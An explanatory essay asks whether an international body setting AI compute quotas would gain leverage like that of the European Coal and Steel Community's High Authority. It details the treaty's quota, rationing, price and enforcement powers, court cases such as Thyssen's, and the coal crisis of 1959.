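# Would an international body setting compute quotas gain the leverage of the Coal and Steel Community's High Authority?

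## What was the High Authority, and what is a compute quota?

The European Coal and Steel Community was an international organisation that joined the coal and steel industries of six states (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) in one common market. Its founding treaty, the Treaty of Paris, took effect in 1952 and expired in 2002. The Community's executive, the High Authority, could issue binding orders to firms and governments in all six states. In an emergency, it could limit how much coal or steel firms produced, or allocate the available supply. The High Authority lasted until 1967, when its powers passed to the European Commission.

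Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would give an international body similar control over computing power. The body would cap how much computing power anyone may use to train AI systems, or assign an amount to each state or firm. The High Authority is a natural comparison because few other international organisations have had the legal power to ration something that whole economies depended on. People who make this comparison can still disagree about which body would have more leverage.

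### The Community and its institutions

Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed the Community on 9 May 1950. In his statement, published in full in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* (1950), he called for all French and German coal and steel production to be placed under a common High Authority, in an organisation open to other European countries. The coal and steel regions had long made munitions, and a state that shared control of both materials would find it hard to rearm alone. Schuman said war between France and Germany would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". Coal and steel were also "the basic elements of industrial production", so supplying them to every member on the same terms would begin to tie the economies together.

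Schuman distinguished the plan from the international cartels of the time, which restricted trade to keep profits high. The High Authority was supposed to expand production, whereas a compute quota is meant to limit how much compute is used.

The six governments signed the treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), available in English from CVCE, an online archive on European integration, gave the High Authority nine members, who served six years and decided by majority. The governments agreed on eight of them, and those eight elected the ninth. The governments also chose the president from among the nine, and the first was Jean Monnet, who devised the plan. No more than two members could be nationals of the same state. Members could not take instructions from any government, and they could not have a stake in a coal or steel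 business while in office or for three years afterwards.

The High Authority could issue decisions, which were binding in every detail, recommendations, which fixed an aim and left the means to the recipient, and opinions, which had no binding force. Three other institutions hemmed it in:

- The Council consisted of one minister from each government. Some measures needed its agreement, and an ordinary majority there had to include at least one state that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in the 1950s meant France or West Germany.
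- The Assembly had 78 delegates, whom the national parliaments chose from their own ranks unless a state preferred direct elections. By a two-thirds vote of censure it could force all nine members of the High Authority to resign together.
- The Court had seven judges. States, the Council and, on narrower terms, firms could ask it to annul a decision that broke the treaty or abused the High Authority's powers. It could not redo the High Authority's economic reasoning unless someone alleged an abuse of power or a clear misreading of the law.

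The High Authority had a good deal of freedom in judging economic facts but less in deciding when to intervene. The treaty called for "limited direct intervention" and allowed direct action on production and the market only when circumstances made it "absolutely necessary". It provided for production quotas in a "manifest crisis", its term for a grave collapse in demand, and for rationing in a "serious shortage".

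### Compute and why it looks governable

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Training builds or improves a model by having it process large amounts of data. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but a popular service gives an enormous number of answers. By 2024 most AI compute was already going to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A limit on training alone would therefore mainly restrict the development of new models and, at least at first, leave most of the world's AI activity untouched.

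Compute is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Engineers give the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any run above $10^{26}$ operations. At their rated speed, 20,000 chips that each perform $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would together perform $2 \times 10^{19}$ per second and reach that threshold in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Real clusters run well below their rated speed and would take longer.

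AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, but Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than any of these because authorities can detect it, withhold it and count it, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. When they wrote, a large cluster held tens of thousands of chips and drew as much power as tens of thousands of American households. Authorities can withhold compute because chips are physical objects. A chip's owner can disconnect it or turn a customer away, and a chip doing one job cannot do another at the same time. Algorithms are harder to withhold because anyone can copy a published one for almost nothing, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is easy to count because chips have measurable speed and memory. One Taiwanese company,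 TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, repeats the argument and adds a fifth point, that frontier AI cannot do without compute. It puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent. The brief also describes several difficulties. Chips are politically contested because they can be withheld, and some countries already restrict their export. Developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. Experts disagreed widely over whether rival states could check on each other through devices built into the chips. The optimists said this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists said it was impossible.

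Even if the four properties hold fully, they show only that someone can control compute. A handful of companies and the governments with jurisdiction over them now have that control. An international body would have it only to the extent that those governments handed it over, as the six member states handed over control of their mines and steelworks in 1951.

### A uniform cap and a compute quota

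A uniform cap sets the same ceiling on training for everyone. A compute quota is an amount of compute assigned to a particular state or firm, and it may differ from the amounts assigned to others. Suppose three states, A, B and C, have enough chips to use 100, 30 and 5 units of training compute a year.

| State | Could use | Uses under a uniform cap of 40 | Uses under individual quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
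| A | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 135 | 75 | 75 |

Both arrangements bring the total down to 75. The cap hurts only A, though the rule is the same for all three. Once the states have agreed on 40, the body has little to do except check that nobody exceeds it. The body cannot favour A over B without changing the rule for everyone.

With quotas, the body has decided that A should get ten units more than under the cap and B ten fewer, and it could decide differently next year. B therefore has a reason to care what the body thinks of it, perhaps on matters unrelated to computing.

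The distinction between a quota and a cap is less clean than in the table. If the treaty fixed each quota by a formula, say in proportion to population, the body would have no more to decide than under a cap. With a cap, it would have quite a lot to decide if it could grant exemptions. A quota is also only a permission, so if the body raised C's quota to 15, C would still have to find the chips.

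### What gives a body leverage

Leverage here means the ability to change what a state or firm does by granting or withholding something it needs. Economists who study pressure between states use "power" in a similar sense. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) defines power as the ability to induce a government or firm to take an action it would otherwise not want to take. In their account, the target compares its position if it complies with its position if it refuses, which is called its outside option. It will comply only if that leaves it better off than refusing, so the gap between the two positions is the most that anyone can extract from it.

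For the threat to cut off an input entirely, they derive the size of that gap:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\beta}{\sigma - 1}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\Omega}$$

Here $\Omega$ is the share of the target's spending on inputs that goes to the ones under threat, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, describes how fast output grows as the target uses more of every input. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily other inputs can replace the missing ones. The formula holds for $\sigma$ above 1; at 1 or below, losing a single input stops production. If an input accounts for 5 percent of spending and $\beta$ is 0.9, losing it reduces the target's output by about 4.5 percent when $\sigma$ is 2, but by about 21 percent when $\sigma$ is 1.2, because the input is harder to replace. The formula describes a complete cut-off by a power that is willing to go through with it, and a body that trims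 a quota by a tenth threatens much less than that.

Organisation theorists came to a similar view. According to *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that A's power over B comes from controlling resources that B values and cannot get elsewhere. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built on Emerson in a 1978 book about why organisations give in to outside demands. AcaWiki's summary, *The external control of organizations*, lists what they thought determines dependence: how important the resource is, how concentrated control of it is, and how much discretion the controller has over who gets it.

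The economists' formula leaves out discretion, which matters a great deal for a quota. Nobody can do without water, but a water company that must serve every household at a fixed price has almost no leverage over its customers, because it isn't allowed to cut off anyone it dislikes.

These ideas give three tests for comparing the High Authority with a compute body. The first is worth, or how much the withheld thing matters to whoever lacks it. The second is discretion, or how freely the body can decide who gets how much. The third is the outside option, or what a state or firm can do if it refuses the body's terms, including leaving the agreement. A body that fails badly on any one test has little leverage, however well it does on the others.

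The outside option is also the test that targets can do most to change. Clayton and colleagues point out that a threat to deny China ASML's machines is weaker the more easily China can buy or build close substitutes, and that targets who expect a threat move production home in advance. Large economies are less exposed to begin with because they buy more of their inputs at home. Dependence can also be mutual. Wry and colleagues stress that, on Emerson's account, two parties can each have power over the other. A compute body without its own chip factories or police would depend on its members for both.

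This suggests two opposing answers. One is that the body would be far stronger than the High Authority, because almost every activity uses compute and whoever allocates it has leverage over all of them. Writing on AI governance often raises this kind of worry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes sending the best chips first to a single US-led partnership, concedes that this "would be a concentration of power", from perhaps four leading projects to perhaps one. The other answer is that the body would be far weaker, because it would depend on states that can ignore it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) offers some support for both answers. It warns that central control over access to compute invites abuse by authoritarian governments and capture by the leading AI firms, and predicts that chip-importing states will resist the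 leverage that comes with such control.

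## What could the High Authority order coal and steel firms to do?

Under conditions that the Treaty of Paris set for each power, the High Authority could tell a steelworks how much to produce, what to charge and whether it could borrow to pay for a new furnace. The treaty also set out the role of the Council of national ministers and how much the High Authority could fine a firm that disobeyed. The table follows CVCE's English version of the 1951 text.

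| Power | When it applied | The Council's part | Maximum penalty for a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production quotas (Article 58) | Manifest crisis | Had to agree, by ordinary majority | Value of the excess output |
| Sharing out supplies (Article 59) | Serious shortage | Decided if unanimous; otherwise the High Authority did | Twice the value of the output or deliveries withheld or diverted |
| Maximum prices (Article 61) | When necessary for the treaty's aims, especially low prices | Gave advice | Twice the value of the irregular sales, or four times for a second offence |
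| Minimum prices (Article 61) | Manifest crisis, present or imminent | Gave advice | As for maximum prices |
| Ban on outside finance for a project (Article 54) | Project needed subsidy, protection or discrimination contrary to the treaty | None | The sum improperly spent on the project |
| Demands for information (Article 47) | Whenever the High Authority's work required it | None | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |
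| Levy on production (Articles 49 and 50) | Every year | Gave advice on the method; two-thirds had to approve a rate above 1% | Surcharge of 5% for each quarter of delay |

The High Authority also had to consult the Consultative Committee before it imposed quotas, rationed supplies or fixed prices, but it did not have to take the committee's advice. The committee had 30 to 51 members, with equal numbers of producers, workers, and consumers and dealers.

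### Production quotas in a slump

Under Article 57, the High Authority had to prefer indirect methods. It could work with governments to steady demand, particularly through what public services bought, or use its powers over prices and trade. It could turn to quotas under Article 58 only if demand had fallen and it judged that the Community faced a manifest crisis that indirect methods would not be enough to address. The treaty set no figure for how far demand had to fall, so the High Authority largely decided for itself whether there was a crisis.

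The High Authority needed the Council's agreement to impose quotas. This normally took four of the six members' votes, including France's or West Germany's. A three-three tie was enough if France and West Germany both voted in favour and the High Authority maintained its proposal after a second reading. No single government could therefore block quotas, but France and West Germany could block them together, and either could block them with any two of the other four states.

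The High Authority could not declare a manifest crisis without enough votes from the Council of ministers, however bad it thought the slump was. It faced this problem at the end of the 1950s, when it wanted to declare one in coal (CVCE 1997). If the High Authority did nothing, any government could raise the matter, and the ministers could by unanimous vote require it to introduce quotas against its wishes.

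Quotas were easier to end than to start. Any government could propose ending them, and they then lapsed unless a majority of the Council voted to keep them. If the proposal came from the High Authority, only a unanimous Council could keep them.

The High Authority had to set the quotas "on an equitable basis" after consulting the firms and their associations. It could charge a levy on every tonne above a reference level instead of setting a hard limit for each firm. The money would support firms whose output had fallen below the planned level, mainly so they could keep their workers. The High Authority could also recommend that governments restrict imports, since foreign producers might otherwise sell what Community firms had agreed not to make.

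### A firm that exceeded its quota

A case from the early 1980s, when the European Commission held the High Authority's powers, shows how Article 58 worked for a single firm. In October 1980 the Commission introduced quarterly quotas for steel producers, with a tolerance of 3 percent. The fine was generally 75 ECU for each excess tonne of ordinary steel and 150 for special steels. (The ECU, or European Currency Unit, was a forerunner of the euro.)

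In the first quarter of 1981 Thyssen, a West German steelmaker, produced 3,851 tonnes of hot-rolled strip more than its quota allowed. The Commission multiplied the excess by the standard rate:

$$3{,}851 \times 75 = 288{,}825 \text{ ECU}$$

Thyssen blamed the Commission. A miscalculation had set the firm's quota for the previous quarter 68,035 tonnes too low, and the correction reached the firm only on 17 December. That left too little time to use the whole allowance, and Thyssen fell 12,673 tonnes short of its permitted output, including the tolerance. It made up some of the shortfall in the new year for a customer that needed the steel to keep its plant running. Thyssen also claimed that Commission officials had promised not to fine it.

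The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 16 November 1983* (1983) rejected nearly all of Thyssen's arguments. The judges held that a mistake by the Commission did not entitle a firm to break the law, and that no official could validly promise not to apply it. But they accepted that the late correction had put Thyssen in an exceptional position, and they cut the fine to a token 5 ECU, or 12 German marks.

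The standard fine of 75 ECU a tonne was well below the treaty's maximum, which was the full value of the steel. If Thyssen's strip sold for 300 ECU a tonne and each extra tonne cost 200 to make, exceeding the quota would have earned the firm 100 ECU a tonne before the standard fine and 25 after it. At the maximum, Thyssen would have been fined about 1.16 million ECU and lost 200 ECU on every excess tonne. Some firms faced much larger bills than Thyssen's, up to the 33.4 million ECU that Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, lists for the West German firm Klöckner.

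All of this depended on the Commission being able to check the output that firms reported. Under Article 47 it could demand information and check it, and its inspectors had the same rights in each country as that country's tax officials. The Commission drew up a standard set of records for inspectors to examine, including the log of each cast of steel, the invoices for gas and electricity, the manpower book and the stock book. To hide production, a firm would have had to falsify several of these consistently. Commission agents had been continually present in the steel plants since the end of 1980, according to the *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (1983), written for the Court in a similar case.

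### Sharing out supplies in a shortage

In a shortage, under Article 59, the governments had much less power to prevent action than they had in a slump.

If the High Authority found a serious shortage that indirect methods could not relieve, it had to tell the Council and propose measures unless every minister objected. The Council then had to agree unanimously on which uses had priority and how much would go to the coal and steel industries, exports and other users. The High Authority turned those priorities into production programmes that firms had to carry out.

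If the ministers could not agree, the High Authority itself divided the supplies among the six states, based on their consumption and exports. Where the coal or steel came from did not matter, so West Germany, for example, would have had no prior claim on coal from the Ruhr. Each government then distributed its share at home, except that the High Authority divided the coal and steel industries' portion among individual firms.

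A minister who opposed quotas could therefore keep production free by gathering enough votes, but one who vetoed a rationing plan only passed the decision to the High Authority. Suppose a state expected the High Authority to give it 45 million tonnes of coal. Its minister would have had no reason to accept a Council plan that offered 40, and good reason to accept one that offered 46. The High Authority could thus influence the ministers' bargain without making the allocation itself, because each minister would compare the Council's offer with what they expected from the High Authority.

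The drafters intended this. The British Foreign Office's *Schuman Plan and Allied Controls in Germany* (1951) records a meeting on 21 May 1951 at which British, French and American officials went through the treaty. Western countries were rearming, and West Germany did not belong to NATO. Étienne Hirsch, a member of Monnet's staff and the main French spokesman, explained that the procedure would stop the Germans from using a veto in the Council to disregard the needs of Western defence. If they tried, the decision would pass to the High Authority, which he expected to respect the obligations most member states had taken on.

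Contemporaries could miss the difference between the two articles. Philip's *European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), a report to the assembly of the Council of Europe, defended the treaty against steelmakers who feared a planned economy. Philip assured them that the High Authority could impose quotas or allocate supplies only with the ministers' assent, but the treaty required that assent only for quotas.

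The High Authority had less control over a state's share once the share had arrived. Hirsch said governments could use it as they wished, provided they did not touch deliveries due to other members and consulted the High Authority about exports and about supplies to their own coal and steel industries. If a government undersupplied those industries and Community production fell, the High Authority would reduce that state's next allocation by the same amount. But Hirsch conceded that the High Authority could do nothing if a government cut supplies to its households and other users to export more outside the Community.

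Non-members were in a worse position. With the Council's agreement, the High Authority could limit exports to them from all six member states, and the French confirmed that the treaty contained no safeguard for non-members that lost their supplies.

### Prices

The High Authority was most independent of governments when it set prices. Under Article 61 it had to ask the Consultative Committee and the Council whether a price limit was advisable and at what level, but it could then impose one even if every minister on the Council disagreed. If it did nothing, the ministers could only invite it to act, and that required a unanimous decision.

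In a slump, the High Authority could set minimum prices without the Council's agreement if it judged that a manifest crisis existed or was about to begin. Quotas required both a crisis and enough votes in the Council. A minimum price also reduces output if it is above the price at which firms could sell everything they make, because customers buy less and unsold stock builds up. But nobody assigns the cuts to particular firms, so one with loyal customers may lose almost nothing while a neighbouring one closes. Quotas spread the losses by rule.

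The High Authority could impose maximum prices whenever it thought them necessary for the treaty's aims, even without an emergency. Those aims included the lowest prices that still let firms cover their costs and earn a normal return. The High Authority could also set minimum or maximum prices for exports.

The High Authority could also penalize buyers. It could make firms write its pricing rules into their conditions of sale. If a buyer broke those conditions, the Authority could restrict Community firms' right to deal with that buyer, and for repeated breaches it could temporarily shut the buyer out of the market. This came closer than any other peacetime power in the treaty to cutting off a named customer, though the customer could appeal to the Court.

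### Investment

The High Authority had more power to finance investment than to order it. It could lend to coal and steel firms, or guarantee their loans from others, without the Council's permission. It needed the Council's unanimous approval to finance projects outside the two industries that would help them, such as electrifying a railway.

The High Authority could also require firms to submit their investment plans in advance and give an opinion on each plan. It sent the opinion to the firm and its government and published a list of the opinions it had given. A firm could normally ignore an unfavourable opinion. Philip wrote that such firms could "do what they like, but only at their own risk", and would get no financial help from the High Authority.

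An opinion became binding only if the High Authority found that the project would need subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty prohibited. The firm could then use only its own funds. Hirsch's delegation told the British that this ruled out all unsecured loans, from banks or governments. A profitable steelmaker could still pay for the plant from its earnings, but a firm that depended on credit would have to give up the project.

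British officials asked whether Article 54 would hold back the German steel industry. The French replied that it was not meant to restrain capacity in any country, and would check only nationalistic expansion that relied on protection. In a secret memorandum to his colleagues, the UK Cabinet's *Schuman Treaty* (1951), the British foreign secretary, however, described Article 54 as probably Britain's most effective long-term safeguard against excessive growth in German steel capacity. He was guessing how the High Authority would behave, based on his expectation that French interests would be well represented on it. Article 54 itself gave the High Authority no general veto over investment.

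The High Authority had firmer control over how firms combined. Under Articles 65 and 66, it could ban cartels, and most mergers in the two industries needed its approval in advance. If firms merged illegally, it could order them to separate and, if they refused, arrange a forced sale of the assets. It could decide individual cases without a Council vote.

### Money, enforcement and duration

A levy on coal and steel production gave the High Authority its own income, so it did not depend on annual contributions from governments. The rate could not exceed 1 percent of the average value of the products unless two-thirds of the Council approved a higher one. The High Authority could spend the proceeds on administration, research, help for workers who lost their jobs, and backing for its loans. It could also borrow, but only to make loans.

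The High Authority had no police or bailiffs, so Article 92 required member states to enforce its fines on firms in their territory through their ordinary legal procedures. National officials could check only that the document imposing the fine was genuine, and only the Community's own Court could suspend collection. A French steelmaker that refused to pay would therefore have faced French enforcement officers, and the French government could not lawfully have stopped them.

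The High Authority could not fine governments. If a state broke its obligations, the High Authority could record the breach in a formal decision and set a deadline for compliance, and the state could appeal to the Court. If the state still did not comply, the High Authority could, with the approval of two-thirds of the Council, withhold money it owed the state or let the other members depart from the common-market rules to offset the damage, for instance by restoring tariffs. These limits mattered most for rationing under Article 59, which relied on governments to distribute their shares properly.

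The treaty ran for fifty years and had no clause on withdrawal. Governments could amend it only if all of them ratified the change. If the High Authority needed to do something the treaty did not provide for, every minister had to agree.

### How freely could it choose who got what?

Article 58 left little room for discretion. The 1980 quotas applied to individual firms and cut their output by fixed percentages from past levels, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1980). In the Thyssen case, the Commission argued that it had no discretion over the size of the firm's quota. It had more freedom over which products to include. It had exempted tubes and tinplate but not electrical sheet, which Thyssen called discrimination. The Court of Justice upheld the choice because production of electrical sheet had also fallen, by 29 percent since 1974.

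The Commission had even tried to limit its own freedom over fines. When the Italian steelmaker Lucchini exceeded its quota by 5,488 tonnes, the Commission applied the standard rate and demanded 411,600 ECU. Lucchini objected that the treaty set only a maximum fine, so the Commission had to weigh each case. Reischl sided with the Commission on this point, because firms might otherwise think they could break the quotas and face only trivial penalties. Four months later, in the Thyssen judgment, the Court held that the Commission remained free to adjust the amount. A fixed fine makes a threat more believable, but it also prevents the authority from offering a firm leniency in return for something else.

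Rationing under Article 59 gave the High Authority the most discretion. It had to take account of consumption and exports, but the treaty contained no formula for weighing them. Hirsch admitted that the French wording was fairly vague, and said that nobody could be precise about a period of fifty years. Two honest officials could have started from the same figures and given Italy quite different amounts of coal. But the Italian government decided which Italian factories outside the coal and steel industries went without coal.

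A price limit applied to a product rather than to a particular seller, and the treaty banned discrimination between comparable buyers. A limit could still affect regions very unevenly. A low maximum price for coal would have hurt high-cost Belgian mines long before it hurt the Ruhr, so the High Authority could put pressure on a region without naming it. The levy gave it almost no way to do this, since the rate depended on the type of product and was capped at a low level.

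The High Authority was freest to choose between individual firms when it made loans, because it could lend to one steelworks and refuse another. Refusing a loan was one of its weaker threats, however, since the firm could borrow from a bank instead unless the project broke the treaty's rules on subsidy and protection.

The Court could annul any of these decisions for abuse of power. In the French administrative law that influenced the Court's design, abuse means using a power for a purpose other than the one for which the law granted it. The High Authority could reduce a state's coal allocation because the state needed less coal, but if it did so because it disliked the state's foreign policy, the state could ask the Court to annul the decision.

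## How much leverage did these powers give in practice?

The High Authority capped coal prices in 1953, but when it asked to impose coal quotas in 1959, the ministers refused. Nobody used the treaty's quota power until October 1980, when the European Commission, the High Authority's successor, set compulsory quotas for steelmakers that lasted until June 1988. The quota article was the same in 1959 and 1980, but by 1980 the governments had tried for several years to rescue their steel industries separately and failed.

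### Coal prices and supplies in 1953

Until early 1953, all six governments controlled domestic coal prices. The High Authority took over price control in March, a month after the common market for coal opened. According to its first general report, *Changes in the markets for coal, iron ore and scrap metal* (1953), it limited the average price of each category of coal in each coalfield and the price of any single grade within a category. A few scarce grades had their own limits.

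The High Authority set these ceilings close to the prices that mines already charged, because import quotas and some subsidies were disappearing at the same time and it did not want to add another shock. In France, the average price in the coalfields did not change.

The High Authority had some influence on German coal prices. At the start of 1953, German mines charged foreign buyers 5 marks a tonne more for hard coal than they charged domestic buyers. The German government planned to close the gap by raising domestic prices. The High Authority warned that it might amend the new price list unless the government adjusted the list before publication, and the government took this into account. In the end, buyers elsewhere in the Community paid more than German buyers only for coke, by 1 mark a tonne. The High Authority wrote this account for an Assembly that could dismiss it, so the account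 may be too favourable.

The High Authority also used its power to ration coal as a threat. Coking coal, which steelworks need, was still in short supply, and the High Authority announced that it would not ration supplies as long as producers delivered the minimum tonnages they had promised and did not increase exports to non-members. But the shortage was already easing. Imports of American coal had fallen from 7.2 million tonnes in the last quarter of 1951 to about 2.5 million a year later, and stocks at the pitheads had nearly tripled to 8.7 million tonnes in the year to March 1953. A country that disliked its share could have bought more from the United States.

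Later price figures suggest that the ceilings may have had some effect in the Ruhr. The European Communities' *Comparaison des prix des principales sortes de charbon* (1963) shows that the price of one grade of Ruhr anthracite rose by 2 percent between 1953 and 1956, while the price of the same grade rose by 9 percent in Belgium and 10 percent in the Netherlands. By 1962 the Ruhr price was 34 percent above its 1953 level, and the Belgian price was 25 percent above. A ceiling that held down Ruhr prices while coal was scarce would produce this pattern, but differences in costs or demand could also have produced it.

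Belgian mine owners challenged the compulsory prices in court and lost. In *Fédération Charbonnière de Belgique v High Authority* (1956), the European Court of Justice confirmed that the High Authority could fix Belgian coal prices during the transitional period.

The High Authority had much less success with steel prices. Firms had to publish their prices and keep to them, but by 1954 the High Authority admitted that most did not. It therefore let them deviate from their published prices by up to 2.5 percent, a concession known as the Monnet margin. Challengers from France and Italy took this to the Court, which struck it down. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) points out that only the High Authority was actually held to the rules. The French government, meanwhile, kept controlling domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty.

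### The levy, the American loan and investment

The levy was always far too small to steer the industry. It began at 0.3 percent of the value of output in January 1953, under the ECSC High Authority's *High Authority Decision No 3-52 ECSC* (1952), and rose to 0.9 percent that July. CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate* shows it falling from 1955, to 0.2 percent in 1962. On steel valued at 100 dollars a tonne, a firm would have paid 90 cents a tonne at the highest rate and 20 cents in 1962.

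The High Authority's first large loan came from the United States in 1954. According to US State Department records, Monnet wanted 400 million dollars and told American officials that less would be inadequate. They settled on 100 million, according to the department's *U.S. Loan to the European Coal and Steel Community*. The Community had estimated that it needed 1,750 million dollars over four or five years for coking coal, coke and iron ore, including miners' housing and power stations at the pits. The loan covered less than 6 percent of that estimate, which did not include steelworks.

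The High Authority could have used even a small fund to reward firms that followed its advice, but it told Washington that it would not. A US State Department telegram of January 1954 describes its role as "an informed and prudent lender" that would check whether projects were sound and had no wish to direct firms' investments. By March 1955 it had lent 75 million dollars of the money. Lending later became one of the Community's main activities. *The borrowing policy of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Tosolini, 2024) puts the Community's total borrowing between 1954 and 1997 at up to 26 billion dollars.

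Firms had other sources of money, however. The French government gave its steelmakers cheap, state-guaranteed loans, and West Germany offered tax credits and favourable loan terms. Italy built up its steel industry with public investment, tariffs and subsidies, some under exceptions that were supposed to last five years. Italian output rose from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961.

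There is little sign that the High Authority's opinions on investment plans changed what firms built. William Diebold, an American economist who studied the Community's first years, found little evidence that the Community had altered the pattern of production or trade in coal and steel. If the opinions had redirected much investment, that pattern should have changed. A few firms may still have dropped weak projects after an unfavourable opinion, which national totals would not show.

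### The coal crisis of 1958 and 1959

By the end of the 1950s the Community had too much coal, although its founders had worried about a shortage. Oil and gas were replacing coal, and lower transatlantic freight rates had made American coal cheap in Europe. Even coal from the Ruhr, the Community's most competitive coalfield, went unsold, according to CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997).

TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported a coal surplus of more than 14 million tonnes in the Ruhr, where mines had laid off 20,000 men, and 7 million tonnes in Belgium. At the output the High Authority forecast for 1959, the Ruhr's surplus equalled about six weeks of production and Belgium's nearly fifteen. Belgium therefore needed help far more urgently than West Germany.

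The ECSC's High Authority wanted to declare a manifest crisis, limit each firm's production and reduce imports. It took 1954 as the baseline for imports because it was the only recent year when imports had matched the Community's needs. The figures below come from its first detailed plan, *Programme d'action sur le marché charbonnier transmis par la Haute Autorité* (1959).

| Coal imports from non-members (thousand tonnes) | 1954 | 1958 | Proposed limit, 1959 |
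|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 3,881 | 12,887 | 4,850 |
| France | 2,215 | 4,893 | 2,775 |
| Italy | 4,842 | 7,538 | 6,050 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 852 | 2,319 | 1,065 |
| Netherlands | 2,129 | 4,000 | 2,660 |
| Community | 13,919 | 31,637 | 17,400 |

The limits would have cut imports by 45 percent from their 1958 level. For production, the plan gave each firm a reference figure, the average of its 1958 output and sales. A firm that produced and sold more than this would pay a levy, starting at 1 dollar a tonne and rising by a dollar for each further 1 percent, up to 5 dollars.

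Suppose a mine had produced 1,000,000 tonnes in 1958 and sold 900,000. Its reference would be 950,000 tonnes, and each 1 percent step 9,500 tonnes. If it produced and sold 980,000 tonnes over the next year, it would owe:

$$9{,}500 \times 1 + 9{,}500 \times 2 + 9{,}500 \times 3 + 1{,}500 \times 4 = 63{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

The money would go to firms that had stayed below their references.

The ministers disliked this, and the High Authority retreated. In its *Aide-mémoire de la Haute Autorité* (1959), dated 2 May, it accepted that individual quotas were unnecessary as long as firms kept to their existing plans. It asked instead for two looser limits. A firm could produce no more than 105 percent of its reference, and its stocks could grow by no more than 4 percent of the reference. The firm would pay 5 dollars for each tonne above either limit. Under these limits, the mine in the example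 could have produced and sold 997,500 tonnes without owing anything.

The High Authority's final plan, *Propositions de mise en oeuvre des articles 58, 74 et 95* (1959), brought back individual limits but applied them to sales, so a mine could keep digging and store the coal at its own expense. Firms could also pool their limits, so one firm's unused allowance could offset another's excess. The High Authority based the limits on forecasts of 1959 production, which totalled 242.4 million tonnes. Permitted imports brought this to 259.8 million, slightly more than the 258.3 million it expected the Community to need.

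The High Authority was therefore asking for the power to hold firms to roughly what they already expected to produce. The production limits would have cost the mines little unless the forecasts proved wrong, which suggests that some ministers objected to the power itself. The import limits would have been a greater sacrifice, particularly for Italy, which mined less than a million tonnes of coal a year and would have had to replace cheap American coal with more expensive coal from its neighbours.

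On 14 May 1959, the ministers of France, West Germany and Italy voted against the High Authority's quota plan, and those of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it, according to Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, a report for *Le Monde*. In CVCE's later account, all six opposed the plan, but Laybourn was reporting from the meeting and gives the vote country by country. Luxembourg decided only after the chairman had pressed it several times. If either France or West Germany had changed sides, the High Authority would have had its quotas.

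The chairman, French industry minister Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, said that most ministers did not think the crisis was widespread and expected it to pass. They thought the plan gave officials too much control over the economy, and that a supranational authority should not restrict the output of individual firms. France also objected to applying the same measures to countries at different points in the business cycle. TIME reported that France had hinted it might disobey an order to cut production, since helping the Belgians this way would mean "exporting unemployment into France".

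West Germany feared a move towards a planned economy, and it already had another way to protect its mines, a duty of 20 marks a tonne on imports above a duty-free allowance of 5 million tonnes. The High Authority had recommended that allowance.

Belgium did get help. Its minister had warned that if the Council agreed on nothing, Belgium would separate its coal market from the rest of the Community. That evening the ministers backed several measures:

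- The High Authority would spend 5 million dollars instead of 2 million on miners working short time, to top up their unemployment benefit by 20 percent of their previous wages until September.
- Belgian mines would lower their prices under closer supervision, with subsidies from their own government.
- The High Authority would pay part of the labour costs when mines closed in stages.

The ministers did not approve further aid for storing unsold coal. Belgium then closed its least profitable pits and reduced output. This small member had successfully used the threat of leaving the common market in coal against the Community.

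After 1959 the High Authority had less influence, though it could still act alone in some areas. In the 1960s, when governments could not agree on how far to protect their steelmakers from cheap imports, it issued recommendations that required a tariff of at least 9 percent. The French government complained about the method. But the Court's coal and steel caseload fell from an average of 31 cases a year from 1958 to 1963 to 5.5 a year from 1964 to 1969. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority was no longer making much policy worth challenging.

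### From voluntary restraint to compulsory steel quotas

World demand for steel collapsed after 1974. Within a year, prices inside the Community had fallen by 40 percent and export prices by 50 percent. France asked for a declaration of manifest crisis in 1975 but did not get one. West Germany opposed strong intervention, so the Commission at first mostly watched the market.

In 1976 the steelmakers formed an association, EUROFER, and the Commission negotiated voluntary production limits with it. A tougher plan followed in 1977 under the commissioner Étienne Davignon, with minimum prices, import barriers and aid for firms that reduced capacity. It worked only in part, as competitive producers around Brescia in northern Italy and some French and German firms refused to follow it. Some gave customers secret rebates or delivered more steel than the customers had ordered, supposedly by accident.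 The Commission fined about twenty firms in 1978 and 1979 for breaking the price rules.

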